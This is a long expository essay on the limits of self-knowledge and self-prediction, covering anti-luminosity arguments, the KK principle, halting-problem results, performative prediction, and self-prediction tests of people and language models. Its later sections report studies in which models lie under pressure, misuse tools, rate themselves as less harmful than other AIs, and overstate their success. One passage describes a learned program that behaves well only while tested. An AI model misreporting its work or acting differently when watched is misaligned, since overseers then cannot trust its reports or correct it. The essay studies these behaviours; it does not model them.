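The usual defence of the margin is that a belief isn't knowledge if it could easily have been wrong. In Srinivasan's example, someone looks through a window and correctly believes it is raining, but a prankster is showing a film of rain on a screen outside. She doesn't know it is raining, because she would have believed the same thing if the rain had just stopped. Philosophers call this requirement safety, and it says that a belief counts as knowledge only if it is true in all sufficiently similar cases in which the person holds it.

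Safety alone doesn't establish the margin. Berker (2008) objected in *Luminosity Regained* that Nora might stop believing that she feels cold at the exact moment she stops feeling cold. She would then have no false belief that morning, and her last true belief could be safe.

Srinivasan replies that the similar cases include ones that didn't happen. People tend to believe the same things in very similar situations. Someone who thinks a jar of 1,000 marbles contains a lot would be disposed to think the same about a jar of 999. So even if Nora happened to stop believing at the right moment, she could easily have gone on believing for another millisecond, so her belief just before the boundary wasn't safe.

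Berker also worried that this reasoning could be repeated until it implies that someone could believe she feels cold while feeling extremely hot. Srinivasan accepts that such a person is possible, for example after prolonged psychological priming. But in a long chain of cases, each can be similar to the next without the last being similar to the first. This person's case therefore needn't be similar to Nora's, and it doesn't undermine what Nora knows at dawn.

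As Srinivasan says, this defence relies on an empirical assumption about how creatures like us form beliefs. It leaves open whether some possible agent could have luminous states. To extend it to an artificial or imaginary agent, one would have to check whether that agent's beliefs about itself also carry over from one state to very similar ones.

### If believing it makes it so

The reply also assumes that Nora's feelings could stay the same while her beliefs about them changed. Weatherson and Berker both questioned this. In *Luminous Margins* (2004), Weatherson suggested that feeling cold and believing that one feels cold could be the same brain state. Berker proposed that what someone feels could depend on how she responds to it. On such a view, someone who has done all she can to decide whether she feels cold believes she is cold if and only if she feels cold. Nora then can't have a false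 belief about whether she feels cold in any similar case, so every such belief is safe.

Srinivasan concedes that her first defence fails here and turns to degrees of confidence. She argues that to know something, a person must also not be almost as confident of it in a similar case where it is false. Nora's confidence falls gradually. A moment after she stops feeling cold, she no longer believes that she feels cold, but she is still nearly confident enough to believe it. By this stricter standard, she didn't know that she felt cold a moment earlier, when she still did.

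Berker thinks the standard is too strict. He imagines someone whose feeling of cold can be measured in "freezons", from 50 at dawn to −50 at noon. Her confidence that she feels cold rises and falls exactly with the number of freezons, and drops below the level needed for belief just as she stops feeling cold. It is hard to see how she could be more reliable, yet the standard implies that near the boundary she doesn't know how she feels.

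Srinivasan answers with the case of Henry, who watches a glass fill with water. His confidence that the glass is at least half full always equals the share of it that is full, and he believes this whenever his confidence is 50 per cent or more. His beliefs are never wrong. But when the glass is a fifth full, he is still 20 per cent confident that it is at least half full, although anyone can see that it isn't. Confidence that tracks a quantity in this way is therefore not a model of perfect reliability.

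This shows that Henry could do better, but it doesn't show that he lacks knowledge when the glass is exactly half full. Srinivasan's example of the barns is more relevant. Mirra sees a row of real barns in the distance with a row of fake ones behind it. She believes something only when she is at least 70 per cent confident of it. She is 70 per cent confident that the first row consists of barns and 69 per cent confident that the second row does. So she believes only the first claim, which is true, but it seems odd to say that she knows it. Srinivasan adds that someone who is almost confident enough to believe a falsehood will sometimes act on it.

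A defender of luminosity can say that feeling cold is nothing more than judging, after reflection, that one feels cold. There would then be no separate sensation for the judgement to be wrong about, and comparisons with barns and glasses wouldn't apply. Srinivasan allows this reply but thinks it makes self-knowledge very different from other knowledge, since getting it right would no longer be an achievement. The reply is also of little use to an agent that wants to know something about itself that doesn't depend on its beliefs, such as how much charge is left in its battery.

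### Confidence as a chance of acting

Goldstein and Waxman reject the stricter standard but still reach Williamson's conclusion. They start by defining an agent's confidence in a claim as the chance that the agent relies on it in nearby cases. Suppose a bag contains 99 red balls and one black one, and Billy pays $1 for a ticket that wins $1,000 if the ball he draws is black. He thinks it 99 per cent likely that the ball will be red, but he doesn't rely on its being red, or he wouldn't have bought the ticket. By this definition, his confidence that the ball will be red is zero.

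They then describe an ideally reliable agent, which relies on a claim in exactly those nearby cases where the claim is true. Its confidence in the claim is therefore the chance that the claim is true in nearby cases.

Suppose the nearby cases on Nora's scale are all readings within 5 points of the actual one, each equally likely. At 49, the nearby readings run from 44 to 54. The agent feels cold in 60 per cent of them, so it is 60 per cent confident that it feels cold. If knowledge requires more than 80 per cent confidence, the agent knows that it feels cold only below 47. Between 47 and 50 it feels cold without knowing it, although it is as reliable as Goldstein and Waxman think an agent can be.

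This argument assumes only that knowledge requires high confidence. It also gives a smaller margin than Williamson's. If the same formula applies to the agent's confidence that it knows, each level of knowledge requires a margin of 3 points instead of 5. A confidence threshold of 90 per cent would raise the margin to 4 points, and a threshold of 50 per cent would reduce it to zero. So in this symmetrical example, feeling cold is luminous for the ideal agent if knowledge requires only confidence above 50 per cent.

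But it is odd to call the ideal agent ignorant. At 49 it relies on feeling cold, and it would have stopped relying on this if it had stopped feeling cold. One could reasonably say that it knows how it feels, and that averaging over nearby cases measures how close it is to the boundary rather than how well it knows which side it is on. Goldstein and Waxman's argument therefore depends on their definition of confidence. They partly support this definition by using it to explain, for instance, why people are less willing to rely on a belief when a mistake would have serious consequences.

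### Knowing what one probably doesn't know

Nora could also settle for a probability instead of knowing how she feels. At 48, if we count only whole-number readings, she can't rule out any of the 11 readings from 43 to 53. She feels cold at seven of them, so if all 11 are equally likely, the probability that she feels cold is 7/11, or about 64 per cent.

That probability is no more luminous than her feeling. It would have been 100 per cent at a reading of 43 and 18 per cent at a reading of 53. Nora can't rule out either reading, so for all she knows her probability is anywhere from 18 to 100 per cent. She can still be disposed to bet at suitable odds without knowing what those odds are. A logical inductor is better off because its probabilities are prices that it computes. But even its introspection theorem, which guarantees that it learns whether a price is in a given range, doesn't cover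 prices too close to either end.

In *Very Improbable Knowing*, Williamson (2013) shows that someone can know something even when it is very improbable, on their own evidence, that they know it. He imagines a clock with one hand and no marks on its face. Someone looking at it from a distance can tell roughly where the hand is but can't tell neighbouring positions apart.

The same thing happens on Nora's scale. At 30, the most she knows about the reading is that it is between 25 and 35. At 31 she wouldn't know this, because she couldn't rule out 36, and at 29 she couldn't rule out 24. So she knows that the reading is between 25 and 35 only if it is exactly 30. That is one of the 11 readings she can't rule out, so the probability that she knows it is 1/11, or about 9 per cent, although she does know it. If the margin is *h* steps wide, the probability is

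1/(2*h* + 1).

With readings in tenths of a point, the margin is 50 steps and the probability is about 1 per cent.

This low figure is for the most precise thing Nora knows. When she knows the coarser claim that she feels cold, the probability that she knows it is always higher. It is lowest at a reading of 44, where she would know the claim at 6 of the 11 readings she can't rule out, or about 55 per cent. It is 91 per cent at 40 and 100 per cent below 40.

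The probability that an agent knows a claim can be much lower if the possibilities are arranged differently. In one of Williamson's models, an agent knows a claim in its actual state but can't rule out 99 other states. The claim is true in all 99, but in each of them the agent couldn't rule out a further state in which it is false. The probability that the agent knows the claim is then only 1 in 100. Coarseness alone therefore doesn't keep this probability high, although the problem is mild when the states lie on a simple scale.

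Williamson also considers agents that don't know how wide their own margin is. If their evidence makes it equally likely that the margin is wider or narrower than it actually is, the probability that they know the most precise fact they do know is at most one half and may still be close to zero.

Williamson describes a character called Hamlet, for whom an action is rational only if he knows a certain fact. Hamlet knows it, but his evidence makes it almost certain that he doesn't know it. Williamson concludes that it is rational for Hamlet to act, and that he would have a good excuse for not acting but no justification. An agent that checks whether it knows something before acting on it could therefore reject much of what it knows.

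One could avoid Hamlet's predicament by treating knowledge as just high probability, but Williamson argues in *Probability and Danger* (2009) that safety depends on what could go wrong, not on how probable it is. Small risks add up. If an agent has 1,000 independent beliefs, each 99.9 per cent likely to be true, the probability that all are true is only 37 per cent. If 99.9 per cent were enough for knowledge, the agent could know each of them but not their conjunction, even after deducing it correctly.

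### Reading a clock as a measurement

*Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock* objects that Williamson's argument relies on unusual assumptions about observational error. In an ordinary measurement, the observer estimates a value and allows a range around the estimate. If the hand is at 23 minutes, the estimate might be 22 or 24. Several positions of the hand can then produce the same range, so an observer can know that the hand is in that range without the hand being at its exact centre.

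Williamson's paper has a model that separates a quantity's real value from its apparent one. Suppose a fuel gauge reads 30 litres. If the tank really contains 30, the driver knows that it contains between 25 and 35, a margin of 5 litres either way. If the gauge is wrong, Williamson adds the error to that margin. With 33 litres in the tank, the error is 3, so the driver knows only that it contains between 22 and 38 litres. With 35 litres, she knows only that it contains between 20 and 40.

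In this model, the driver can know that there are between 25 and 35 litres only if the gauge is exactly right. Even if she knows exactly what the gauge reads, the probability that she knows this is again 1/11 when we count whole litres. So separating appearance from reality doesn't by itself remove improbable knowing. But the result depends on the rule that even a small error in the gauge makes the driver know less.

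### Does knowing imply knowing that one knows?

According to the KK principle, anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* explains that knowledge would then be a luminous state. The principle is false on Nora's scale, because between 40 and 45 she knows that she feels cold without knowing that she knows it.

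Robert Stalnaker and Daniel Greco have defended the KK principle by treating knowledge roughly like the information in a gauge. A state carries the information that something is true if, under normal conditions, the agent would be in that state only if it were true. Suppose that under normal conditions a fuel gauge is never wrong by more than 5 litres. A reading of 30 litres then carries the information that the tank contains between 25 and 35 litres. It carries this information in every normal case, whatever the exact amount of fuel, so a driver who has the information also has the information that she has it, and the KK principle holds.

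This gives a rule for the fuel gauge. If the error is at most 5 litres, the driver knows that the tank contains between 25 and 35 litres. If the error is larger, the range she knows widens just enough to include the true amount. With 33 litres in the tank, she now knows that the amount is between 25 and 35, and she would know the same at any other amount in that range. She therefore knows that she knows it, and improbable knowing no longer arises.

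The two rules differ most at the edge of the normal range. If the tank contains exactly 35 litres, then under the second rule the driver knows that it contains no more than 35. She would have believed the same thing, falsely, if there had been slightly more fuel and the gauge reading had been the same. Someone who thinks that knowledge needs a margin for error will therefore deny that her actual belief is knowledge. A defender of KK has to say that the extra fuel would have made the conditions abnormal, and that a belief can be knowledge even if it would be false in abnormal conditions.

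This dispute has limited bearing on luminosity, because the KK principle can be true without making ordinary conditions luminous. If the gauge reads 47 and the tank contains 47 litres, the driver can't rule out 52 under either rule. So she doesn't know that the tank contains less than 50 litres, even though it does.

Kevin Dorst gives another argument for KK, based on conditional statements. *Indicative Conditionals and Epistemic Luminosity* (Hewson and Kirkpatrick, 2022) examines its main premise, that someone who is certain of one thing and leaves another open is certain that if the second is true, so is the first. Nora might be certain that she feels cold but leave open that she doesn't know it. By the premise, she should then be certain that "if I don't know that I feel cold, I feel cold". That sounds absurd, and denying KK seems to allow her to be certain of it. But it might sound absurd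 only because someone who says that she feels cold usually implies that she knows it.

*Anti-luminosity* holds that Williamson's argument about feeling cold fails, but it agrees with him that KK is false and offers its own counterexample. It also gives a simple refutation of the claim that people always know whether they feel cold.

One can also deny KK and still hold that agents sometimes have every level of knowledge. On Nora's scale nobody has ten levels, because each level requires the same margin. Suppose instead that each margin is half the one before, so that the first is 5 points, the second 2.5 and the third 1.25. The margins never total more than 10, so at any reading below 40 Nora has every level of knowledge that she feels cold. Between 40 and 45 she has some levels but not all. Williamson warns, however, that there is no obvious way to choose the margins for higher levels that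 isn't arbitrary.

Sven Rosenkranz has proposed that the argument doesn't apply to the condition of not being in a position to know that one isn't in a position to know something. He identifies this condition with having justification for believing that thing. Smith's *Is ~K~KP a Luminous Condition?* examines the proposal critically. With a fixed margin of 5, the condition is no more luminous than feeling cold. The reading must be 50 or above for Nora to be able to know that she isn't in a position to know that she feels cold. The condition therefore holds at exactly the readings at which she feels cold, but she can know that it holds only below 45. Rosenkranz's proposal thus requires a different account of the margin.

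### Keeping the margin and the introspection

Denis Bonnay and Paul Égré combine margins for error with the KK principle by changing how one evaluates statements about knowledge. In the standard semantics, whether Nora knows at 42 that she knows she feels cold depends on what she would know at each reading she can't rule out. One of these is 47, where she couldn't rule out 52, so at 42 she doesn't know that she knows.

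In their semantics, what she knows depends only on the readings she can't rule out from where she actually is. At 42 these run from 37 to 47, and she feels cold at all of them, so she knows that she feels cold. When we consider the possibility that the reading is 47 and ask whether she knows that she feels cold, we use the same list again. She does, so she knows that she knows, and the same applies at every further level. If she doesn't know something, she also knows that she doesn't.

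Nora still needs a margin of 5 points to know that she feels cold, so at 48 she feels cold without knowing it. The margin no longer applies to statements about knowledge, so higher levels of knowledge require no extra margin. At 44 Nora knows that she knows she feels cold, even though she can't tell 44 apart from 45, where she wouldn't know that she feels cold.

Whether this solves the problem depends on what the agent needs its self-model for. If it is reviewing the information it has now, it can use one list for every level. If it wants to know whether it would still have that information in a state it can't tell apart from its own, it has to work out a new list for that state, and each further level requires another margin.

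## Do the limits bind ordinary agents or only contrived ones?

Nora would hardly notice the limit on what she can know about her readings if they seldom came near the boundary between feeling cold and not feeling cold. The diagonal limits might be just as easy to avoid, because each proof needs only one program that does the opposite of what is forecast, and perhaps nobody will ever run it.

### Most programs fall off the tape

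No algorithm solves the halting problem for every program. But Hamkins and Miasnikov proved in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (2013) that a fast algorithm solves it for almost every program in one common model of computation.

Their machine has a head that reads and writes 0s and 1s on a tape with a left end but no right end. A program has *n* states. For each state and symbol, it specifies what to write, whether to move left or right, and which state to enter next. The head starts at the left end of the tape. If it moves past that end, it falls off and the computation stops, but this doesn't count as halting.

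Suppose we pick one of the *n*-state programs at random. Whenever the machine enters a state for the first time, its next move is equally likely to be left or right. If *n* is large, the machine takes many steps before it returns to an earlier state, and until then the head moves at random. George Pólya proved in 1921 that such a random walk eventually falls off the end of the tape with probability 1. Half of all programs fall off at the first step, and for very large *n* about 92 per cent do so within 100 steps. If an algorithm runs each program for *n* steps, nearly all of them will therefore fall off in that time.

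We can learn little from this about programs that do anything interesting. Hamkins and Miasnikov point out that their proof fails if the tape has no left end, and they find this dependence on the model unsatisfactory. Across all types of Turing machine, they can guarantee an answer for only about 13.5 per cent of programs, those that contain no instruction to halt. They also compare the situation to C++, where almost every program is trivial if we count text with syntax errors as a program that does nothing.

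### Programs that keep their share

Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, consider programming languages that waste less space on trivial programs. A language is optimal if its shortest program for any output is at most a fixed number of bits longer than the shortest one in any other language. They prove that in an optimal language, every algorithm for the halting problem fails on a share of the programs of up to *n* bits that stays above some positive constant as *n* grows. Giving no answer counts as failing, and the result also holds for algorithms that toss coins. Nancy Lynch and others had proved similar results under stronger assumptions.

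Ignoring small overheads, the proof runs as follows.

1. Let *H* be the number of programs of up to *n* bits that halt. Someone who knows *H* can run all these programs until *H* of them have halted, and then name a string that none of them outputs.
2. This procedure is itself a program for that string, so it must be longer than *n* bits. *H* therefore has no description much shorter than *n* bits.
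3. Suppose an algorithm is wrong about only one program in 2^*d*. Its number of yes answers then differs from *H* by at most about 2^(*n*−*d*), and recording the difference takes about *n* − *d* bits.
4. This gives a description of *H* that is about *d* bits too short, unless *d* is small.

The share of hard cases doesn't shrink as programs get longer, because a program can carry useless padding. In a typical optimal language, a program might use its first 1,000 bits to run the algorithm on itself and do the opposite of what the algorithm predicts, and ignore the rest. One program in 2^1000 starts with those bits, whatever the length, but nobody would ever meet such a program by chance. Bienvenu and colleagues also prove that a single positive error rate applies to all algorithms at infinitely many lengths, but they don't calculate it.

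Both theorems concern programs picked at random, whereas evolution, training or engineers have shaped the agents we meet. We therefore can't learn how often those agents run into the limits by counting programs.

### A horizon for every environment at once

Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, makes a more general claim, that an agent cannot compute how long its own predictions will stay accurate. The agent's environment is chaotic, so an initial error ε grows at least as fast as *C*ε*e*^(λ*t*), where λ is positive. The error therefore reaches a tolerance δ after at most

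*T* = (1/λ) log(δ/*C*ε)

steps. Ganguly's proposition is that no consistent reasoning system can compute the agent's prediction horizon "for arbitrary deterministic environments" of this kind. A proof sketch appeals to the halting problem and Gödel's second theorem.

The word "arbitrary" makes the proposition much weaker than it sounds, because a single method must work for every environment, including those that contain computers running any program. An agent in one known environment may have no difficulty. Under the chaotic doubling rule, for example, λ is ln 2 and *C* is 1. If the agent knows the starting number to within one part in a billion and tolerates an error of 0.1, the formula gives 26.6, so the agent can work out for itself that its predictions are good for 26 steps.

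Another problem with the proof sketch is its claim that the agent would have to simulate forever to find out whether its error ever exceeds the tolerance. If errors grow as fast as the paper assumes, they must exceed the tolerance by time *T*, so an agent that knows λ and *C* only has to simulate until then. A full proof would have to use environments in which the agent can't work out λ and *C*. The paper's conclusion that long-horizon reasoning and self-verification "inevitably degrade" doesn't follow.

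### Reactions that nobody designed

Some agents, such as players of matching pennies and other competitive games, react to forecasts without being designed to. Warnings also tend to lead people to prevent what was predicted. A traveller who expects to miss her train leaves earlier, and *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that prompts public health measures against the outbreak.

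Computer scientists call this performative prediction, a term introduced in *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020). Once an institution starts using a model with parameters θ, new data come from a distribution *D*(θ) that depends on the model. The model is performatively stable if no other model fits those data better, meaning that θ minimises the risk on *D*(θ). Retraining a stable model on the new data gives the same model back, so stable models are fixed points of retraining.

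The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes loan applicants who change their finances to suit a credit-scoring model until the model no longer works. *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) gives the example of a police force that sends more officers wherever its model predicts crime.

A stable model can still be a bad one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) likens stable points to echo chambers, because the data a model produces give no reason to abandon it, even if another model would do better on the data its own use would produce. For example, a bank that refuses all loans in one district never collects evidence that people there would have repaid. The agent that never enters the corridor is stuck for the same reason.

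Stability may also require more than one model. Suppose a navigation app announces the probability that a bridge will be faster than a tunnel. If it announces more than 50 per cent, drivers crowd onto the bridge and the tunnel is faster. Otherwise they crowd into the tunnel and the bridge is faster, so no single number is stable. But if the app switches at random between 49.9 and 50.1 per cent, the bridge is faster half the time, and no fixed number would fit the combined data noticeably better. This mixture is stable to within a small error, although each announcement favours the slower route.

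*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a large class of learning algorithms converges to stability. It is enough that an algorithm's long-run average loss is no worse than that of the best fixed model on the same data. Each new model changes the world again, so *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) looks for stable mixtures that need few changes of model. It notes that earlier work reached stability without restricting how the world reacts.

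Real drivers, like Simon's voters, don't all switch at the same number, so for crowds a bad fixed point is usually a greater danger than having none. A fixed point is more likely to be missing in competition, where a single opponent can respond sharply.

### Predicting somebody else

The diagonal limits also depend on who is making the prediction. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Scott Aaronson points out that self-reference can't stop Alice from predicting Bob if she has slightly more computing power than he does. A single program can simulate any *n*²-step program in about *n*^2.0001 steps, and the time hierarchy theorem rules out only methods that take significantly fewer than *n*² steps.

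Alice still has to keep her prediction from Bob until he acts. She can seal it in an envelope, or send it to him encrypted and reveal the key later. Bob can't work it out himself, as Scriven's machine does, unless he can match her calculation. Aaronson therefore looks for limits in what Alice can physically find out about Bob. He cites an early measurement by Soon and colleagues, who used brain scans to predict, at least four seconds ahead, which of two buttons a person would press. They were right about 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50.

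An agent predicting itself lacks Alice's advantage in computing power and can't always keep its prediction secret. But it may also predict itself poorly because it lacks information. The direction of the errors can help distinguish these causes. Dawid's opponent makes high forecasts too high and low forecasts too low, so no fixed correction helps. If the errors instead go mostly one way, the agent could remove much of the error by adjusting every forecast by the same amount.

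### How well people predict themselves

People's errors about their own future behaviour are mostly overestimates. *Positive associations between day-level physical activity and healthy eating* compares what people on a health course intended to do the next day with what they then did. Their intentions exceeded their behaviour on 59 per cent of days for physical activity and 66 per cent for healthy eating, and the average shortfall was about 10 points on a scale with a midpoint of 50. In *From Intention to Enactment*, more than a third of the students who intended to exercise regularly did not later report doing so. Those with definite plans and stronger habits were more likely to follow through.

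People tend to treat an intention as a forecast, though it isn't quite one. Poon, Koehler and Buehler (2014), in *On the psychology of self-prediction*, describe how people rely too heavily on their current intentions and allow too little for obstacles and competing demands. These people weren't defying their forecasts and, if anything, had a reason to make them come true.

People forecast the coarse, long-run level of their feelings much more accurately than its daily changes. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, participants forecast how they would feel the next day. When someone expected their positive feeling to be 10 points above their usual level, they later reported only about 3 points above it. But if one person's forecasts averaged 10 points higher than another's, that person's actual feelings averaged 8 to 9 points higher.

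Some self-forecasts fail for reasons outside the person. *Electronic Gaming Machine Consumers' Understanding of Past & Future Spending* asked 149 gamblers to estimate their net winnings or losses over the next 30 days. The 26 who were exactly right had all estimated zero and then didn't play. Nobody else came within 10 per cent. The most common mistake was to underestimate losses, but part of the error must come from the machines' randomness.

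People can also be too pessimistic about themselves. According to the University of Miami's *Why people struggle to predict their own future decisions* (2026), participants in an experiment acted as if they might make mistakes later, although they almost never did. They also undervalued future payoffs because they found them hard to imagine. Together, these tendencies explained the behaviour of about 90 per cent of participants. Because the error is so regular, it looks like a wrong belief about oneself that experience could correct.

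### How well language models predict themselves

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested 12 language models on nine evaluations of behaviour, such as lying under pressure or misusing tools. One evaluation measured, for each exam subject, how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. The model was then asked to predict these rates, and its predictions were scored by their correlation with the actual rates, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no correlation.

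When the models saw only a description of the situation, the correlation between their predictions of their own behaviour and what they did averaged 0.04. It rose to 0.19 when they saw their own record in other conditions, and to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. When the same models saw those questions and predicted what "capable AI agents in general" would do, the correlation was 0.28. The average behaviour of other models, which requires no self-report, was a better predictor still, at 0.53. Frontier models' reports about themselves were not detectably more accurate than those of smaller models.

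Self-reference doesn't explain these results. The models made their predictions separately from the behaviour being measured, so they couldn't see a prediction and act against it. Their predictions were also no less accurate when the question wasn't about themselves. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models have learned from text how AI assistants generally behave and know little about their own tendencies. Asking models about themselves mainly added a flattering bias, with predictions of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

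Models also overestimate their abilities. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident about succeeding at tasks, although most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chance of success before starting a task. GLM-5.2's average estimate was 13 percentage points too high, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B's was 38 points too high. On a harder benchmark, the gaps were 15 and 41 points.

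The error can be just as large after the work is finished. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Gemini agents that had completed their tasks estimated their success rate at 77 per cent, but it was actually 22 per cent. They had no actions left to predict, so the diagonal and speed limits can't explain the error. Asking the agents to look for bugs in their work reduced the overconfidence, as one would expect if they had been judging it carelessly.

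Models may predict their own output better when it is only a few words ahead. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked models to name, without reasoning first, a particular one of the first ten words of their reply. Most of the listed models were right 40 to 60 per cent of the time. Across this and other tasks, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it (*p* = 0.021). *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) similarly found that a model's own explanations help predict its behaviour more than those of another model that gave the same answer.

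Other tests found no such advantage. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two small models learned to predict their own behaviour from examples, but each learned to predict the other equally well from the same examples. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) found that a simple statistical classifier that sees only the input can match the models' performance. It also notes that a model might predict its reply by working out the reply internally and reading off the answer. The model would then be running itself rather than finding a shortcut.

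One of Naphade and colleagues' experiments looks more like a shortcut. They gave GPT-5.2 ethical dilemmas with two options and recorded how often it chose each one after reasoning at length. They then asked it to predict these choices without reasoning. Its predictions matched its reasoned choices more closely than its immediate answers to the dilemmas did, so it could partly anticipate the outcome of reasoning it hadn't done. But it may not have been predicting itself. In a different model, the researchers found that asking for a prediction spread the model's attention more widely over the dilemma's text, so the request might just produce a more careful quick answer.

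The clearest sign of a real limit comes from training. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour, but the training also changed that behaviour, so the records described the models as they were before training. On a measure of how readily a model agrees, Llama-3.3-70B shifted by 0.27 and Gemma-4-31B by only 0.05. This is the fixed-point problem of a published forecast, which can change the outcome it predicts. In this case the changes were small enough that predictions could still be accurate. When the researchers measured the trained models again, the correlation between predicted and actual behaviour was 0.93 for Llama, up from 0.46, and 0.95 for Gemma, up from 0.76.

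## Why do researchers disagree on how much this matters?

The researchers in this dispute accept the theorems but disagree about whether limits on ideal agents apply to limited ones, whether failures occur without an adversary, and whether the purpose of the work is to build agents or to understand them. Most set out their positions between 2015 and 2019, years before the recent tests of how well language models predict themselves.

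### Do limits on ideal agents apply to limited ones?

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard thinks an agent with limited resources can model itself without circularity. He considers an agent deciding whether to acquire more computing power. If it plans by looking ahead, it has to work out what it would compute with the extra power, which it can't do with the power it has. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), he proposes that the agent learn from its past instead. For each past step, it calculates how well things went afterwards and records the result as if it were another observation. It then learns to predict these results from its actions. If adding memory has usually been followed by better results, the agent will rate adding memory highly without simulating itself with more of it. Hibbard sees no circularity in this because the agent learns only approximate models of itself and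 its environment.

This deals with the regress in which a self-model must contain a complete model of itself, but not with the diagonal argument, because an agent that reads a yes-or-no forecast and defies it makes the forecast wrong however roughly it was calculated. Hibbard describes a similar case in matching pennies, where an opponent with more computing power has learned to predict the agent. An accurate model then implies that the agent will lose whichever side it picks. Hibbard therefore adds the option of choosing at random, which wins half the games, and has the agent evaluate this option without regard to which side comes up. Reflective oracles also avoid contradictions by randomising, so Hibbard's limited agent needs the same remedy as an ideal one.

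Demski and Garrabrant defend the study of ideal agents against the objection that nobody could ever run such abstract models. They argue that the models are meant to explain something that also matters for programs people can run. But they add that whatever makes a model impossible to run can also make it too unlike the thing it should explain.

They think AIXI has this problem. Its total prediction error exceeds that of any given program by at most a fixed amount, even if none of its hypotheses is true. But without a true hypothesis, its beliefs may swing back and forth forever, its probabilities may not be calibrated, and it may misidentify causes. An embedded agent that approximated AIXI more closely would still lack a true hypothesis.

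One reader of the forum version of MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* went further and argued that theories of this type can't guide a limited agent at all. They typically require an agent to search through every strategy it could carry out and follow the best, but no agent can carry out that search. Any useful method that a real agent can use, such as averaging several models, is already part of one of those strategies, so the theory adds only what real agents can't do. A strong chess player may make the same moves as someone who consulted every player in the world and gave the most successful ones the most weight, but she isn't approximating that procedure.

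Other readers replied that chess programs do use a shortened version of an ideal method. Searching every line of play to the end would be perfect but takes far too long, whereas searching a few moves ahead and then estimating who is winning works well. The objector answered that a method doesn't work well just because it is a shortened version of an ideal, and gave the example of cutting off a series for π. Ten terms of 4 − 4/3 + 4/5 − 4/7 + … give 3.04, while ten terms of a faster series give five correct decimal places.

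The objector seems right about methods, but the argument is weaker against impossibility results. A forecaster can't gain abilities by losing computing power, but an agent with less computing power may be easier to forecast, because it can't defy a forecast it can't work out. An agent that forecasts itself could benefit from this only if the part that decides had less computing power than the part that forecasts.

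In 2025, Wyeth and Hutter called reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to an ideal theory of embedded agents. Reflective AIXI uses a reflective oracle to consider worlds containing agents like itself. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so a program can approximate reflective AIXI with guesses that improve the longer it runs. Nobody has shown this for ordinary AIXI, which may be harder to compute unless one tolerates small errors. Putting the agent inside its world may therefore have made the agent easier to approximate.

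But they also consider it a serious limitation that reflective AIXI has unlimited computing power, which makes it unclear how it would treat improvements to itself. A proof by Hibbard suggests why this matters. It shows that an agent never modifies itself if it is outside its environment, has enough resources to calculate its best policy, and would change that policy only for a definite gain. A theory of such agents can't help with the decision Hibbard started from, because they have no use for more computing power.

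A theory can also have too few assumptions. In a framework by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, the environment computes a new agent at every step, and the agent has no separate observations or actions, so it is about as embedded as an agent can be. Hibbard objects that the framework gives no way to calculate the probabilities it relies on, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a framework with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

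Hibbard would have reason to reconsider if agents with learned, approximate self-models kept making errors of self-reference as they gained data and memory. A proof that such agents become calibrated and can judge improvements to themselves without special treatment of self-reference would weaken Demski and Garrabrant's case. Wyeth and Hutter's case would be stronger if someone built a time-limited version of reflective AIXI and its performance declined only gradually as the limit was tightened.

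### Do the failures need an adversary?

The known failure of joint AIXI depends on an opponent who picks the agent's actions. John Wentworth thinks reactions to a model are a problem even without an opponent. In *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* (2019), he says the biggest barrier to a theory of how embedded agents model their world is that the world can react to a map's predictions and make them false. His example is someone in New York's transport department who keeps checking Google's traffic map and closing roads to make it wrong. The map can also become wrong without anyone intending it, because the quiet roads it recommends fill up if enough drivers follow its advice.

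Still, predicting the drivers is a much milder problem than predicting the official, because some forecast about a crowd would probably come nearly true, as one does for Simon's voters.

Demski and Garrabrant worry about adversaries that developers create by accident. Suppose we want a program that only prints 1s, and a single 0 would be a disaster. We can't understand the code, so we can only watch the program run. Some programs of *L* bits print 1s for a very long time before they print a 0. The longest such wait grows faster than any computable function of *L*, so no computable testing schedule is long enough for every *L*. The average wait also grows this fast. There are about 2^*L* programs of this length, so the average is at least about the longest wait divided by 2^*L*, which still grows faster than any computable function.

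That average is a poor guide to a typical program, because nearly all of it can come from a single program that a random choice would almost certainly miss. But developers search for programs that perform well rather than choosing at random, and Demski and Garrabrant argue that a powerful search may find one that has its own goal and behaves well only while being tested. Such a program can make its errors when they do the most damage. This is a good reason not to rely on averages, although it doesn't establish how often searches find such programs.

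Competition also produces adversaries, even among programs with no rule to defy forecasts. In Hibbard's software experiments, two programs repeatedly played matching pennies, and each used a lookup table to learn the other's patterns of play. The tables started at the same length, but a program's table grew when it won and shrank when it lost. Over a wide range of settings, one program eventually took all the memory and the other could never recover, so a program could lose everything by being predictable. The contest became stable if the programs made random moves more often.

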